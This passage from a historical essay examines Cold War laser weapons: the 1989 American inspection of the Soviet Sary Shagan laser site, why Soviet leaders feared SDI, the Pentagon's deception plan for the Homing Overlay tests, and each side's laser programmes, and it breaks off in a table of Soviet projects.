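But the papers also show that the public denial was misleading about the site's purpose. The weak laser belonged to a system called Terra-3K, which engineers used to perfect the guidance of anti-satellite weapons. It stood in for the powerful laser that such a weapon would need. The staff warned that any specialist would see at once that the laser was not a measuring instrument. They also mentioned plans to build an experimental anti-satellite installation called Gamma at the range by 1991.

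### Three hours at the site in July 1989

Two years later, with Gorbachev's personal approval, Velikhov got his way and took ten Americans to Sary Shagan on 8 July 1989. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that favours arms control, organised the delegation and sent three of its staff, including the physicist Thomas Cochran. The others were Congressmen Robert Carr, Jim Olin and John Spratt, the Senate aide Christopher Paine, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, and reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

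Von Hippel's account appeared alongside an article by Velikhov in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. The group spent only about three hours at the site. The final permission came after the Americans had reached the Soviet Union, so they had not brought a laser expert, the specialist the Central Committee staff had worried about. But they brought back videotape and more than 100 photographs, which experts inside and outside the US government examined. American intelligence confirmed from the outdoor pictures that the site was the one in the Pentagon's sketch.

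The facility housed two laser systems that shared one beam director, the set of movable mirrors that points the light at a target. One system had 19 ruby lasers of five watts each, about 100 watts in total, according to *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989). The other was a carbon dioxide laser, which makes infrared light. The hosts gave its output as 20 kilowatts, four times the figure in the secret papers of 1987, and said that only one or two kilowatts reached the beam director. The computers took punched cards and used 1960s technology.

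Soviet engineers told the group that they used the lasers a few times a week to track aircraft fitted with reflectors, at ranges of up to 60 or 70 kilometres. They had also tried to track a satellite that carried a reflector, most recently in August 1988, but could not keep the beam on it.

The visitors could not measure laser power and had only their hosts' figures, but they could check some of the hardware. Light from the carbon dioxide laser had to bounce off a mirror 30 centimetres wide, and von Hippel judged that a beam from any hidden laser would have had to take the same path. The mirror had no cooling and seemed to be coated with a kind of gold that reflects about 99 percent of such light, so it would have absorbed 20 kilowatts from a two-megawatt beam. Outside air also blew dust into the optics whenever the crew uncovered the beam director, and in a strong beam each speck would have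 burned a hole in the coating.

Even if the full 20 kilowatts had left the building in a perfect beam, the beam would have spread to about 43 metres across at a height of 500 kilometres. A satellite there would have received less than a hundredth as much power from the laser as from the sun.

The group walked through an empty underground hall about a kilometre away. It was some 70 metres long, with heavy walls and blast doors. Their hosts said the hall dated from around 1970 and was meant for a powerful laser, and that one plan had been to power the laser with chemical explosions. Velikhov wrote that the government had stopped this work around 1972, after scientists sent it a critical report.

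The group concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. The two-megawatt chemical laser that SDI had built at White Sands in New Mexico was also roughly 1,000 times more powerful than the beam leaving the site. The exact factor depends on the kind of damage, since dazzling a camera takes far less light than burning a satellite's structure. But even if the estimate was off by a factor of fifty, the laser would still not have been the weapon in the sketch.

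### Why the Pentagon kept its estimate

Four days after the visit, the Pentagon announced that its analysts had watched the videotape and that there was "no change in our estimate". Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Rick Oborn, maintained that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* includes no calculation from him to counter the visitors'. The Pentagon was asking Congress for $94.5 million that year for its own anti-satellite work, and cited the Soviet capability as a justification.

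Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, made a better argument. He said the visitors had taken a "snapshot" of part of a much larger military effort, and that it was irresponsible to call the centre harmless on that basis. In 1987, Central Committee staff had predicted almost exactly this response.

The Soviet papers show that Gaffney had a point. They list another laser system at the range, Omega-2M, with a gas laser of about 0.7 megawatts, 35 times the power of the strongest the visitors described. The staff wrote that it was for air defence and had nothing to do with satellites or missiles, which fits the Pentagon's claim in 1986 that the range had several lasers for air defence. The papers give no details of Omega-2M's mirrors or tracking, which would determine whether it could have harmed a satellite. If it was a carbon dioxide laser with a perfect one-metre mirror, its beam at 500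 kilometres would have been about three times as strong as sunlight, which might have disrupted a sensor but would not have burned through metal.

Velikhov must have known of such work, because in 1987 he had described himself as its scientific director. The lasers his guests saw were real and weak, but he had chosen which buildings to show them. He did concede during the tour that the tracking research could in principle help to design an anti-satellite weapon.

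It is sometimes right to keep an estimate after an inspection. In September 1987 Velikhov took members of Congress to the half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Pentagon wrote afterwards that nothing they saw had changed its view that the radar was for detecting missiles, and two years later the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. Nothing the visitors saw at Krasnoyarsk conflicted with the American estimate, whereas the uncooled mirror at Sary Shagan did, because a weapon's beam would have ruined it.

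Spratt said that American intelligence experts had doubted the threat from the laser centre even in 1985, because they saw no sign of a large enough power supply, but had shared their doubts only in classified briefings. In an August 1989 article that The Living Moon reproduces, von Hippel and Cochran accused Pentagon officials of inflating the threat by publishing only the worst case in the booklets.

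The visitors also believed that the CIA's assessment had been consistent with what they found, which is harder to accept. In the secret estimate of December 1985, the CIA and the other agencies credited two lasers at the range with "potential" anti-satellite capabilities, and thought such lasers might destroy or interfere with satellites in low orbit. Some agencies dissented on other weapons in the same list, but none did on the lasers. Individual analysts may well have been sceptical in briefings. The agencies' joint judgement was more cautious than the Pentagon's caption, but it still overrated the laser that the visitors saw.

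Later accounts leave some questions about the site open. Steven Zaloga reported in *Jane's Intelligence Review* in 1997 that Terra-3 had tracked the American space shuttle at low power in October 1984, causing malfunctions and distressing the crew. That is hard to reconcile with engineers who could not hold their beam on a satellite fitted with a reflector. Zaloga also wrote that the visitors had seen only an aiming device for the main beams, though he agreed that Terra-3 had never become a practical weapon.

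### Suspicion moves to Dushanbe

By the time of the visit, the Pentagon's interest had shifted to the mountaintop site near Dushanbe that had puzzled the agencies in 1985. Officials had suspected this site before the visit, so they did not invent the suspicion to escape the result at Sary Shagan. In February 1986, *Soviets Lead in Laser Beam Weapons for Space Shield* (Diaz, 1986) reported in the *Washington Times* that officials believed the site would be a laser able to knock down satellites and perhaps missiles. One senior official admitted that the site "hasn't yet put out a single photon" and said only that it "could well be" a laser, a weaker claim than the article's headline.

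In October 1987 a Swedish company, Space Media Network, said it had satellite photographs of an installation at Dushanbe that housed laser weapons. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* replied that the site was an observatory for watching stars and satellites, with nothing more than a one-metre telescope, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). *Pravda* was right about the purpose of the site, which later became known as Okno. But Soviet denials had little credibility after years of false statements about Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989 the hosts at Sary Shagan still refused to describe Dushanbe in detail.

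A Soviet weapon could have been at Dushanbe, or at some other place that no foreigner had visited. Even so, finding nothing at one site should lower an estimate, by an amount that depends on how likely the weapon was to be there. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the Soviet Union has a laser able to damage satellites. If the analyst thinks any such laser is equally likely to be at each of ten sites, finding nothing at one of them lowers the chance only from 50 to 47 percent. But if the analyst had thought it 80 percent likely that any such laser was at the inspected site, the chance should fall to about 17 percent.

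The Pentagon was much nearer to the second position. It had chosen this building to illustrate the danger and had written that lasers there could be used against satellites "today". That claim was useful because visitors could test it. If officials then said the real weapon was somewhere else, they needed new evidence about that site. Otherwise no inspection could have counted against their claim, because the Soviet Union would always have had another closed site.

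Von Hippel and Cochran blamed Soviet secrecy for letting the story of the "killer" laser persist for more than five years, when Moscow could have ended it by opening the site to visitors. The Soviet authorities did begin to show more, and in August 1989 they demonstrated a high-power gas laser to American experts at another laboratory previously closed to foreigners.

### Soviet visitors at an American laser

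On 16 December 1989, a ten-member Soviet delegation led by the arms negotiator Yuri Nazarkin toured an SDI laser in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989) describes their visit to the contractor TRW's test site near San Clemente. Engineers there were developing Alpha, a $250 million hydrogen fluoride laser that the Pentagon hoped to turn into a space weapon.

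The visitors put on sterile suits and climbed into the vacuum chamber that held the laser, which was about 15 metres tall. Reporters could not go with them. The visitors spent about three hours examining the laser's parts, but their hosts did not switch it on. Nazarkin's group could therefore confirm that the machine existed and see how it was built, but had to rely on their hosts' word for its performance, much as the Americans had at Sary Shagan. The delegation was then due to visit Los Alamos to see an experiment with a particle beam carried on a rocket.

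Unlike the July visit, this one was part of official arms talks. About two weeks earlier, American negotiators in Geneva had proposed a treaty on defences in space that would let each side visit the other's laboratories, and they hoped for annual data exchanges. Regular visits would have partly answered Gaffney's objection to snapshots, because inspectors could have returned with specialists and followed a machine as it changed. But each government would still have had to tell the other which laboratories to visit.

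## Why Soviet leaders feared SDI when their own scientists doubted it

Soon after Reagan's speech of March 1983, the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which supervised arms production, set up a panel to assess progress on directed-energy weapons. Velikhov chaired it, and its members came from science, the armed forces and the defence industry. They concluded that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig bases this account on a Soviet memorandum of December 1986 and an interview with a former official, so the panel's detailed reasoning remains unclear.

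Soviet diplomats nevertheless spent years trying to stop SDI, and for much of that time they would not agree to cut nuclear missiles unless the United States limited it. The historian Peter Westwick asks why they did not "sit back and let the Americans indulge their folly". By treating SDI as so important, they gave American negotiators leverage from a system that did not exist.

In March 1986 Gorbachev himself asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" He thought the programme was dangerous but wanted them to get over their "obsession" with it. Seven months later, at Reykjavik, he still refused deep cuts in missiles unless Reagan kept SDI in the laboratory.

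### What the Soviet scientists had ruled out

In 1982, American agencies had similarly expected no Soviet anti-missile lasers to be in service until after 2000. Neither country's analysts said that such weapons would never work. The Soviet Union planned to deploy its next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s, and those missiles would still be in service after 2000, so a weapon 15 or 20 years away could be used against them.

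Soviet scientists could draw on their country's own anti-missile laser programme, which had ended in 1978 because the lasers could not destroy warheads. But its failure was only indirect evidence of what Americans could do with more money and better computers. According to Podvig, the internal reviews also recommended further research on beams, which may have helped the defence industry argue for bigger programmes.

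Velikhov and his colleagues made their doubts public through the Committee of Soviet Scientists, a group that worked closely with American scientists. Its study of SDI, led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev and the defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin, circulated as a draft in 1983 and was published in 1984. Soviet scientists argued that a missile force could get past SDI fairly cheaply if engineers spun the missiles so that a laser did not heat one spot for long, built rockets that burned out sooner, or added decoys. But the published study had a chapter on how weapons in space could destroy targets on the ground, so the best-known Soviet doubters were also giving their leaders a reason to worry.

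Soviet leaders voiced alarm in public before much of this work was done. Within days of Reagan's speech, Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first. But Podvig found that the Military Industrial Commission held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything connected to the speech. There was little to discuss, since the United States did not formally establish SDI until January 1984.

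### A partial shield alongside other new weapons

Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but Soviet experts concluded that no defence could stop every missile. Bateman (2023), in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, reports that some Soviet defence analysts still feared a partly working system, because it could weaken their country's ability to retaliate. This fear was largely consistent with the experts' doubts, since a shield that could not stop a full attack could still stop a weakened retaliation.

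Other American weapons made that worry more reasonable. The United States was improving its missiles' ability to destroy Soviet ones, and in late 1983 it began deploying missiles in Europe that could, in theory, reach Soviet territory at very short notice. Podvig writes that these steps and SDI looked to Soviet leaders like a coordinated effort to overturn the strategic balance.

The first-strike explanation still has two weaknesses. First, Velikhov's panel doubted that even prototypes would exist before about 2000, so a partial beam defence was also a distant prospect. Second, Soviet negotiators did not act as if stopping SDI was their top priority. Podvig points out that they could have offered concessions on missiles in return, but they made no significant change to their 1983 positions when talks resumed in 1985. He concludes that they saw space weapons mainly as an obstacle to talks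 on missile cuts.

His inference is reasonable but not certain, because a negotiator may hold out hoping to get a concession for nothing. Soviet negotiators were also willing to let the Reykjavik talks fail over SDI.

### American technology and Soviet pride

In a private letter to Reagan of 10 June 1985, Gorbachev denied that he opposed SDI out of any fear of "falling behind technologically". The papers his advisers gave him before Reykjavik suggest otherwise. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, quotes several of them in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. He wanted to know why Gorbachev had taken the programme so seriously when, in Yonas's view, it had few if any technical accomplishments by 1986.

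Gorbachev's advisers told him that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on a space-based missile defence. They expected the Americans to begin full-scale development of X-ray lasers and other new weapons in the second half of the 1990s. They also reported that the Americans wanted a multi-layer defence that would let through at most 0.1 percent of attacking missiles.

The 0.1 percent figure would follow from three layers that each stopped 90 percent of what reached them, letting through one missile in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If each layer stopped only 70 percent, 27 in 1,000 would get through, and more would if a single fault, such as a failure of the shared sensors, disabled all three layers. The advisers were passing on an American goal, which a reader without technical training could easily have mistaken for a forecast.

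Velikhov recalled in his memoirs that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990. That was about ten years before his panel expected even a prototype of a beam weapon. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had believed the United States already had a successful technology. Shultz was at Reykjavik, but he was describing Gorbachev's beliefs nearly three decades later, so the briefing papers are better evidence.

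Some Soviet insiders remembered things differently. General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy head of the General Staff, wrote in 1998 that the Soviet Union had been ahead of the Americans in many areas of X-ray laser work. Vitaly Shlykov, who had worked in military intelligence, said that nobody had considered a practical response to Star Wars, but the Soviet programmes of 1985 contradict this claim.

Soviet respect for American technology also went well beyond missile defence. Bateman notes that Soviet officials worried about the software and sensors SDI might produce, because these could widen the gap between the two countries' conventional forces. According to a 1986 American paper in the Reagan Library's files of Jack Matlock, the White House Soviet specialist, SDI was "only one factor" in Moscow's concern, and stealth aircraft and new conventional weapons might have worried Soviet leaders even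 more. If so, their respect for American technology explains why they took SDI seriously, but not why they singled it out.

The ABM Treaty gave Soviet leaders a reason to fear SDI. The Soviet Union had pursued missile defence in the 1960s and then accepted the American argument that defences were destabilising. Now an American president was arguing the opposite. Westwick reports that American analysts at the time considered prestige the most important reason. Soviet leaders felt that they had earned equality with the United States in 1945, lost it because of the American atomic bomb, and regained it at great cost. SDI seemed to threaten it again.

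Gorbachev's letter fits this account. He wrote at length about equality, complained that American bases surrounded his country, and asked Reagan to "look at the situation through our eyes". That June the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, warned Shultz that another letter from Reagan, which never mentioned space, would offend people in Moscow. Shultz reported the warning to Reagan in a memorandum.

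Gorbachev weakened his complaint by overstating it. In a letter to Reagan, he claimed that the mere announcement of SDI contradicted the ABM Treaty, although the treaty did not restrict research. He also wrote that the Soviet Union did nothing to violate the treaty and was not developing "attack space weapons". At the time, the Soviet Union was building the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, and its engineers had been trying since 1976 to design an orbiting laser that could attack satellites. Gorbachev had been in office for three months and may have believed what he wrote, but his letter is better evidence of how Soviet leaders wanted Reagan to see the dispute than of how carefully they kept the treaty.

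### Who gained from the alarm in Moscow

Soviet weapons designers had reason to welcome SDI. Mikhail Gerasev, of the Soviet institute for US and Canadian studies, remembered "zealots" who greeted it "with open arms" and expected to be "showered with funds". The Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft, wanted a large space programme to match the American one. One of its design bureaus had planned armed space stations, including one meant to strike targets on the ground. A Soviet laser scientist told Westwick that the ministry's main analysis institute was a prime source of "hotheads" who believed the most alarming theories about SDI.

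These interests explain why the ministries proposed expensive programmes, but they don't directly explain why diplomats tried so hard to stop SDI. If the designers had cared only about money, they would have had reason to want the American programme to continue. Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet space industry and later oversaw the whole arms industry, said in 1999 that SDI was "a bluff and a myth" and that building it would have been a waste of money for the Americans.

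Podvig argues that Soviet political leaders could not resist their own industry's demand to keep up with the United States, and were not confident that they could control what that industry built. Limits on SDI would have taken away the industry's best argument. Gorbachev could therefore doubt that American lasers would work and still want a treaty against them, because the treaty would also have restrained his own ministries.

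Westwick's account of Soviet politics helps explain why Gorbachev's doubts of March 1986 had little immediate effect. Reformers had only a slender majority in the Central Committee chosen that year, so Gorbachev had to build support one issue at a time. He did not clear out the Defence Ministry until 1987. If he had openly admitted in 1986 that SDI was probably harmless, he would have set himself against both the military and the arms industry.

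In a March 1985 paper, the CIA gave a simpler explanation for Soviet criticism of SDI, calling it the "cheapest and least risky" way to undermine support for the programme in Congress and among the public. Bill Gertz described the paper in the Washington Times, in *CIA: Soviets are developing their own 'star wars' system* (1985). CIA analysts had looked up the Soviet scientists who signed a letter against SDI in the New York Times in April 1983 and found that more than 200 of them, including the Nobel laureates Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, had helped to develop missile defences. The analysts described Velikhov as a "central figure" in Soviet beam-weapon research.

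The CIA was right about Velikhov's work, and he was being less than frank when he demanded that the United States stop research of a kind he had directed himself. But having tried to build beam weapons also put him in a good position to know how hard it is. His panel reached a sceptical conclusion in secret too, where it had no propaganda value, and Podvig thinks the secret findings were almost certainly very close to the public ones.

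According to Gertz, the CIA also thought that Soviet scientists had written their 1984 study as propaganda, because it was widely available in the West but not in the Soviet Union. Podvig writes that the committee's reports were well known in both countries. Both accounts may be right if the later reports reached more Soviet readers than the 1984 study did.

Soviet diplomats used SDI for propaganda. They were already seeking a ban on weapons in space before Reagan's speech, and the speech gave them a larger audience. But propaganda does not explain why advisers gave Gorbachev alarming estimates of SDI in private briefings. They would have had no reason to do so if they had thought it was only a useful talking point.

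### The fear of weapons that could strike the ground

Soviet officials disliked the name SDI and instead used "space-strike weapons", a term the Soviet military had coined for devices in orbit that could hit targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight. Westwick argues that historians have wrongly treated this as rhetoric. He thinks some Soviet leaders feared that the United States was developing a new way to attack them, which would make their reaction less puzzling. Cheap countermeasures such as decoys, which could protect missiles from a shield, would be no use against a laser aimed at Moscow.

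His example is an orbiting 25-megawatt laser, which might deliver nearly as much energy per square centimetre to the ground as to a rising missile. That is far more than it takes to light a fire or kill a person. Weapons designers were also discussing "third-generation" nuclear weapons, which would channel the energy of an explosion in one direction. In one scenario, a one-kiloton bomb about 36,000 kilometres up would emit a microwave beam that could destroy electronics over an area larger than Moscow.

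Such weapons would have given almost no warning. The Soviet general G. G. Batenin told a meeting in Italy in April 1986 that an attack from space could come "in nanoseconds", leaving the General Staff no time to make decisions. He was exaggerating, since light takes about three milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, but that is still too short for anyone to make a decision. It was also unclear how to deter such an attack, because a Soviet leader might hesitate to destroy New York after microwaves had burned out the electronics in Moscow.

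Soviet officials repeatedly warned that space-based weapons could be used for attack. The Committee of Soviet Scientists warned in its 1983 draft that a space-based system could be "a direct weapon of attack", and its published study described beams as especially useful for blinding command centres and cutting communications at the start of a war. Soviet negotiators consistently sought to ban weapons designed to hit the Earth from space, as well as anti-satellite weapons and space-based missile defence. Gorbachev told Reagan in June 1985 that the Americans were really developing "a new strategic offensive weapon", and asked what difference it made whether a first strike came from missiles or lasers. According to Podvig (2013), Soviet leaders were already concerned about American military plans in space, and SDI's reliance on space-based parts convinced them they had been right.

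Some Americans had seen the same possibility. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped create the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that beam weapons overhead could "comprehensively devastate both civilian and military equipment" across large areas. His letter was one of those that interested Reagan in missile defence.

Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, of the think tank R&D Associates, made the fullest study of this kind of attack in May 1985. They calculated how much heat a Soviet laser system strong enough to defend against missiles could deliver to American cities, allowing for beam spreading and air turbulence. They thought the cities would almost certainly burn, each within minutes, and that some fires could start in people's clothing. The United States could then deter an attack only by threatening to retaliate, so lasers would have brought back, in another form, the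 kind of deterrence Reagan had hoped to escape.

The threat depended on fires spreading. Westwick's 25-megawatt laser could deliver a kilojoule per square centimetre to only 2.5 square metres each second, even if the air absorbed nothing. Paper and cloth need much less energy to ignite, so an attacker could start many small fires. But the laser would have to fire for almost two days to deliver as much energy as a one-kiloton nuclear explosion, and a typical strategic warhead was at least a hundred times more powerful.

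American officials began to take the Soviet complaint seriously after Gorbachev spoke about it at length at the Geneva summit in November 1985. Paul Nitze, an adviser on arms control, told Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced". In March 1986 three physicists from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin, briefed the State Department. They judged that lasers would be inefficient at starting fires and useless against missile silos, but that aircraft and submarines in port were more vulnerable. They also found that the most effective use might be to blind soldiers or civilians over large areas, which troubled two of the paper's reviewers.

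The physicists concluded that space-strike weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons, so a country that already had nuclear missiles would gain little from them. This was a good answer to the fear that space weapons would burn cities, but a weaker one to the Soviet scientists who worried about command centres, because an attacker could use lasers to disrupt communications and missiles to do the destruction. The attacker would still have to put very large machines into orbit and send the beams down through cloud.

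It is hard to say how much of the Soviet alarm came from the fear that SDI could be used offensively. Gorbachev raised this fear in private and in public, and again at the Moscow summit of May 1988. But he was negotiating to stop SDI, which gave him a reason to call it offensive whether or not he believed it, even in a private letter to Reagan. Westwick treats the fear as one cause among several.

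The United States could have tested this explanation by offering to ban weapons that strike the Earth from space while keeping the rest of SDI. If Soviet leaders mainly feared attack from orbit, the offer should have softened their position. Shultz had suggested negotiating such limits with the Soviets, but the physicists saw no need for the distinction. Bateman reports that when the idea came up again in April 1987, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, objected that "we ought not to give up any flexibility now". Reagan accepted no limits on military activity in space.

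### The dispute over capability and intent

At Reykjavik, Reagan answered Gorbachev much as the physicists had advised. He said that SDI was not meant to hit targets on the ground, and that no weapon was faster or more reliable than a ballistic missile. The American position was that the United States might become able to attack from space but had no reason to do so.

Gorbachev had rejected this kind of assurance the year before. "Any weapon system is evaluated by its capabilities", he wrote in June 1985, not by public statements about its mission. Reagan agreed in his reply that such matters "cannot be taken on faith", but repeated that the United States had no intention of using SDI to gain an advantage.

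For weapons that take decades to build, Gorbachev had the stronger argument in this exchange. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could deploy a laser shield, so even if he was sincere, he could not promise how later presidents would use it. With about two years of his presidency left, his National Security Council prepared talking points that described deployment decisions as several years away and recommended making sure that SDI outlived the administration.

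Judging a weapon that does not exist yet by its capability leads to a worst-case estimate if every possible use of the research counts. In 1985 SDI could not attack a city, so Gorbachev was judging a forecast of what it might become. The Pentagon had reasoned in much the same way about Sary Shagan. It treated lasers there as anti-satellite weapons because of what they might be able to do. Both governments asked to be trusted about their own intentions while judging each other's research by its most dangerous possible use.

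Gorbachev also wrote that starting SDI was destabilising "regardless even of its final results", and that even uncertainty about a large missile defence would lead to a build-up of nuclear weapons. Soviet planners had to decide on new missiles before they could know whether the American lasers would work, and they would be tempted to build extra missiles in case the lasers did. This argument is the most convincing answer to Westwick's question, because it is consistent with everything the Soviet scientists said. It also implies that better evidence of SDI's technical troubles would have reassured Moscow only if it had ruled out a working defence for decades to come.

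### How American claims added to the uncertainty

American officials often made SDI sound closer to completion than it was. Ken Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, thought Reagan had "vastly exaggerated" its promise by saying a system could be ready to deploy within "a very few years". Adelman suspected that such statements confirmed Gorbachev's worst fears.

Scientists argued most bitterly about the bomb-powered X-ray laser, which Teller championed as the key to missile defence. According to The Nation's *Star Wars II*, he promoted it to Reagan in private meetings arranged by conservative businessmen. William Broad, a science reporter who wrote a book about the affair, concluded that the laser was "in many respects" a lie. In 1998 George Keyworth, Reagan's former science adviser, called it "a pack of lies, unadulterated lies".

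Donald Kerr, then director of Los Alamos, was kinder to Teller and attributed his claims to technical optimism. Kerr thought such optimism was dangerous partly because very few people in government could follow a technical debate well enough to judge it. Similarly, when Gorbachev's advisers told him to expect full-scale development of X-ray lasers in the second half of the 1990s, he could not check the forecast himself, and the scientists who could were competing with generals and ministers for his attention.

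Yonas offers no document that traces the Soviet forecast to Teller's claims, so it isn't clear that they frightened Gorbachev. Soviet scientists were also working on X-ray lasers and may have based the forecast on their own hopes. Yonas also raises the possibility that false technical information the CIA had planted on Soviet buyers of Western technology alarmed Gorbachev's advisers.

### The deception plan for the Homing Overlay tests

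The Pentagon planned to deceive the Soviet Union about the Homing Overlay Experiment, a set of missile-defence tests in which the Army launched interceptors from the Pacific at dummy warheads fired from California. Earlier American interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to destroy a target without one. The new interceptor used an infrared sensor to find its target and was meant to destroy it by collision. The first three attempts missed. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army history, describes the fourth, in June 1984, as the first successful intercept of this kind.

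In August 1993 the New York Times reported that officials had rigged the fourth test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, the story relied on four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, one of whom said that the target had carried a radio beacon to guide the interceptor. The sources described a wider programme to feed Moscow "half-truths and lies", which they said Weinberger had approved. They claimed that the programme helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars, and that some of the false information had reached Congress.

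In The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, former officials disputed the story. Frank Gaffney, who had served in Reagan's Pentagon, said that the interceptor had no receiver for signals from the beacons, which were there for safety on the test range. Daniel Graham, by then a campaigner for missile defence, argued that radio homing would have required a different guidance system and that many engineers at the contractor, Lockheed, would have had to keep quiet. Weinberger said that "you don't use [deception] on the Congress" and that Moscow had known what the Americans were doing. Army officials also denied rigging the test, but they told Aviation Week (1993) that others could have misconstrued some of their actions.

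The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the records. Its report, *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), describes a plan to make near misses look like hits and so influence Soviet views of American missile defence. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target afterwards but did not interfere with the interceptor.

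GAO found that the hit in the fourth test was real. The interceptor had steered by its infrared sensor, and the collision had destroyed the target without help from an explosive charge. But the Pentagon had made the target easier for the sensor to detect. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. The Pentagon had not told Congress about the extra visibility or the deception plan, although GAO concluded that it had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance.

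The plan shows that some American officials wanted Moscow to overestimate their technology, but it can explain little of the Soviet alarm. It never produced a fake hit for Soviet observers to see. Even a convincing fake would have involved a ground-launched interceptor, which had little to do with lasers in orbit. The claim about tens of billions of dollars also conflicts with Podvig's finding that most of the Soviet projects later presented as a response to SDI predated it.

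## What each side built in response to the other's unproven weapon

Keegan lost the public argument of 1977, but by 1980 the Pentagon had begun work on the main parts of an orbiting laser weapon. In 1978 it started Alpha, the laser that Soviet visitors would inspect in 1989, which was meant to produce five megawatts. In 1979 it awarded contracts for Talon Gold, which was to aim the beam to within 0.2 microradians. In 1980 it started the Large Optics Demonstration Experiment (LODE), which was to provide a mirror four metres wide. Pike traces these projects to the uproar over Keegan's claims and writes that they later formed the basis of SDI. If he is right, a mistake about a Soviet rocket site helped produce the American programme that alarmed Soviet leaders a few years later.

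### How far Keegan's claims explain the American laser projects

Pike cites no document for the connection, and the timing alone can't establish it. The projects were also an odd response to Keegan, who had warned of a ground-based Soviet particle beam. According to *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989), a history by the SDI office's own historian, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had run Seesaw under its earlier name, had $69.1 million for high-energy lasers in fiscal year 1981. Particle-beam research got about $30 million. If fear of a Soviet particle beam had decided the spending, particle-beam research should have received more of the money.

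The Pentagon had also been funding research on anti-missile lasers since 1961. By 1972 engineers had raised the power of continuous lasers more than a thousandfold in a decade, and the Pentagon responded by nearly doubling its laser budget. The Air Force shot down a drone with a laser in 1973, four years before Keegan went public. Optica's *Half a Century of Laser Weapons* describes Alpha, LODE and Talon Gold as test equipment that DARPA proposed after a decade of work on high-energy lasers.

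In October 1977 Maxwell Hunter, an engineer at Lockheed, circulated a paper arguing that lasers in orbit could end the dominance of the nuclear missile. He reasoned that laser beams travel at the speed of light and that the space shuttle would make launches cheap, at about $150 a pound. The shuttle never came close to that price. Robinson, who had published Keegan's claims the year before, quoted Hunter's paper at length in *Aviation Week* in October 1978. The paper also reached Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming. In late 1979 Hunter and three other industry experts briefed senators on a fleet of 18 laser stations that would cost about $10 billion.

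Pentagon evaluators thought 25 such stations could be effective against as many as 1,000 missiles, destroying about one per second. At that rate, destroying 1,000 missiles would take nearly 17 minutes, but a missile's engines burn for only three to five. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles together, the stations could destroy about 300 at most before the engines stopped. The Senate voted 51 to 39 against Wallop's proposal to add $160 million for space lasers, but DARPA's laser budget rose by more than 40 percent in a year.

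Pike's explanation fits Harold Brown least well. As defence secretary, Brown had dismissed Keegan's claims, yet in 1980 he told the armed services to emphasise high-energy lasers in space because lasers might revolutionise warfare. A panel of Pentagon advisers had recommended nearer-term uses, such as defending ships. Baucom reports claims that the chairman of the advisory board, who preferred space lasers, misrepresented the panel's findings to Brown.

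American officials had reasons to worry about the Soviet Union that did not depend on Keegan. The number of warheads on Soviet ICBMs tripled during the 1970s, which made American planners fear for their silos. According to the Potomac Institute's *Sword of Heat*, the giant laser facilities the Soviet Union was building also greatly worried American defence experts. Keegan's campaign probably made it easier to ask for money, but the American laser projects had enough other support that the Pentagon might well have started them without him.

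Pike's claim that this work contributed to SDI is much better supported. In Laser Wars' *Building Space-Based Laser Weapons During America's 'Star Wars' Era*, an engineer recalls that his firm advised DARPA and the Air Force on space lasers, and then the SDI office. He helped plan how to combine the Alpha laser with a large mirror.

### The Soviet package of July 1985

Soviet weapons designers used SDI in much the same way, to win support for projects they already wanted to build. By the summer of 1985 they had assembled a large package of projects, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved on 15 July. The goal was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered missile defence, without committing to deploy anything. According to Podvig, talk in Washington of abandoning the missile limits in the 1979 SALT II agreement also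 influenced them.

The package had two parts. The Ministry of Radio Industry ran D-20, which covered ground-based defences. Its main project was A-135, a new interceptor system to defend Moscow, which the ABM Treaty allowed. D-20 also included plans for defending missile silos, such as throwing metal rods into the path of warheads just above the ground. The Ministry of General Machine Building ran SK-1000, which covered space-based missile defence, anti-satellite weapons and studies of weapons that could strike the Earth from orbit.

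The Soviet Union planned a symmetric response, meaning it would develop the same kinds of weapon as the United States. But many of the largest projects began before SDI.

| Project | Purpose | Start | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defend Moscow with interceptors | Approved in 1978 | Experimental service in December 1989 |
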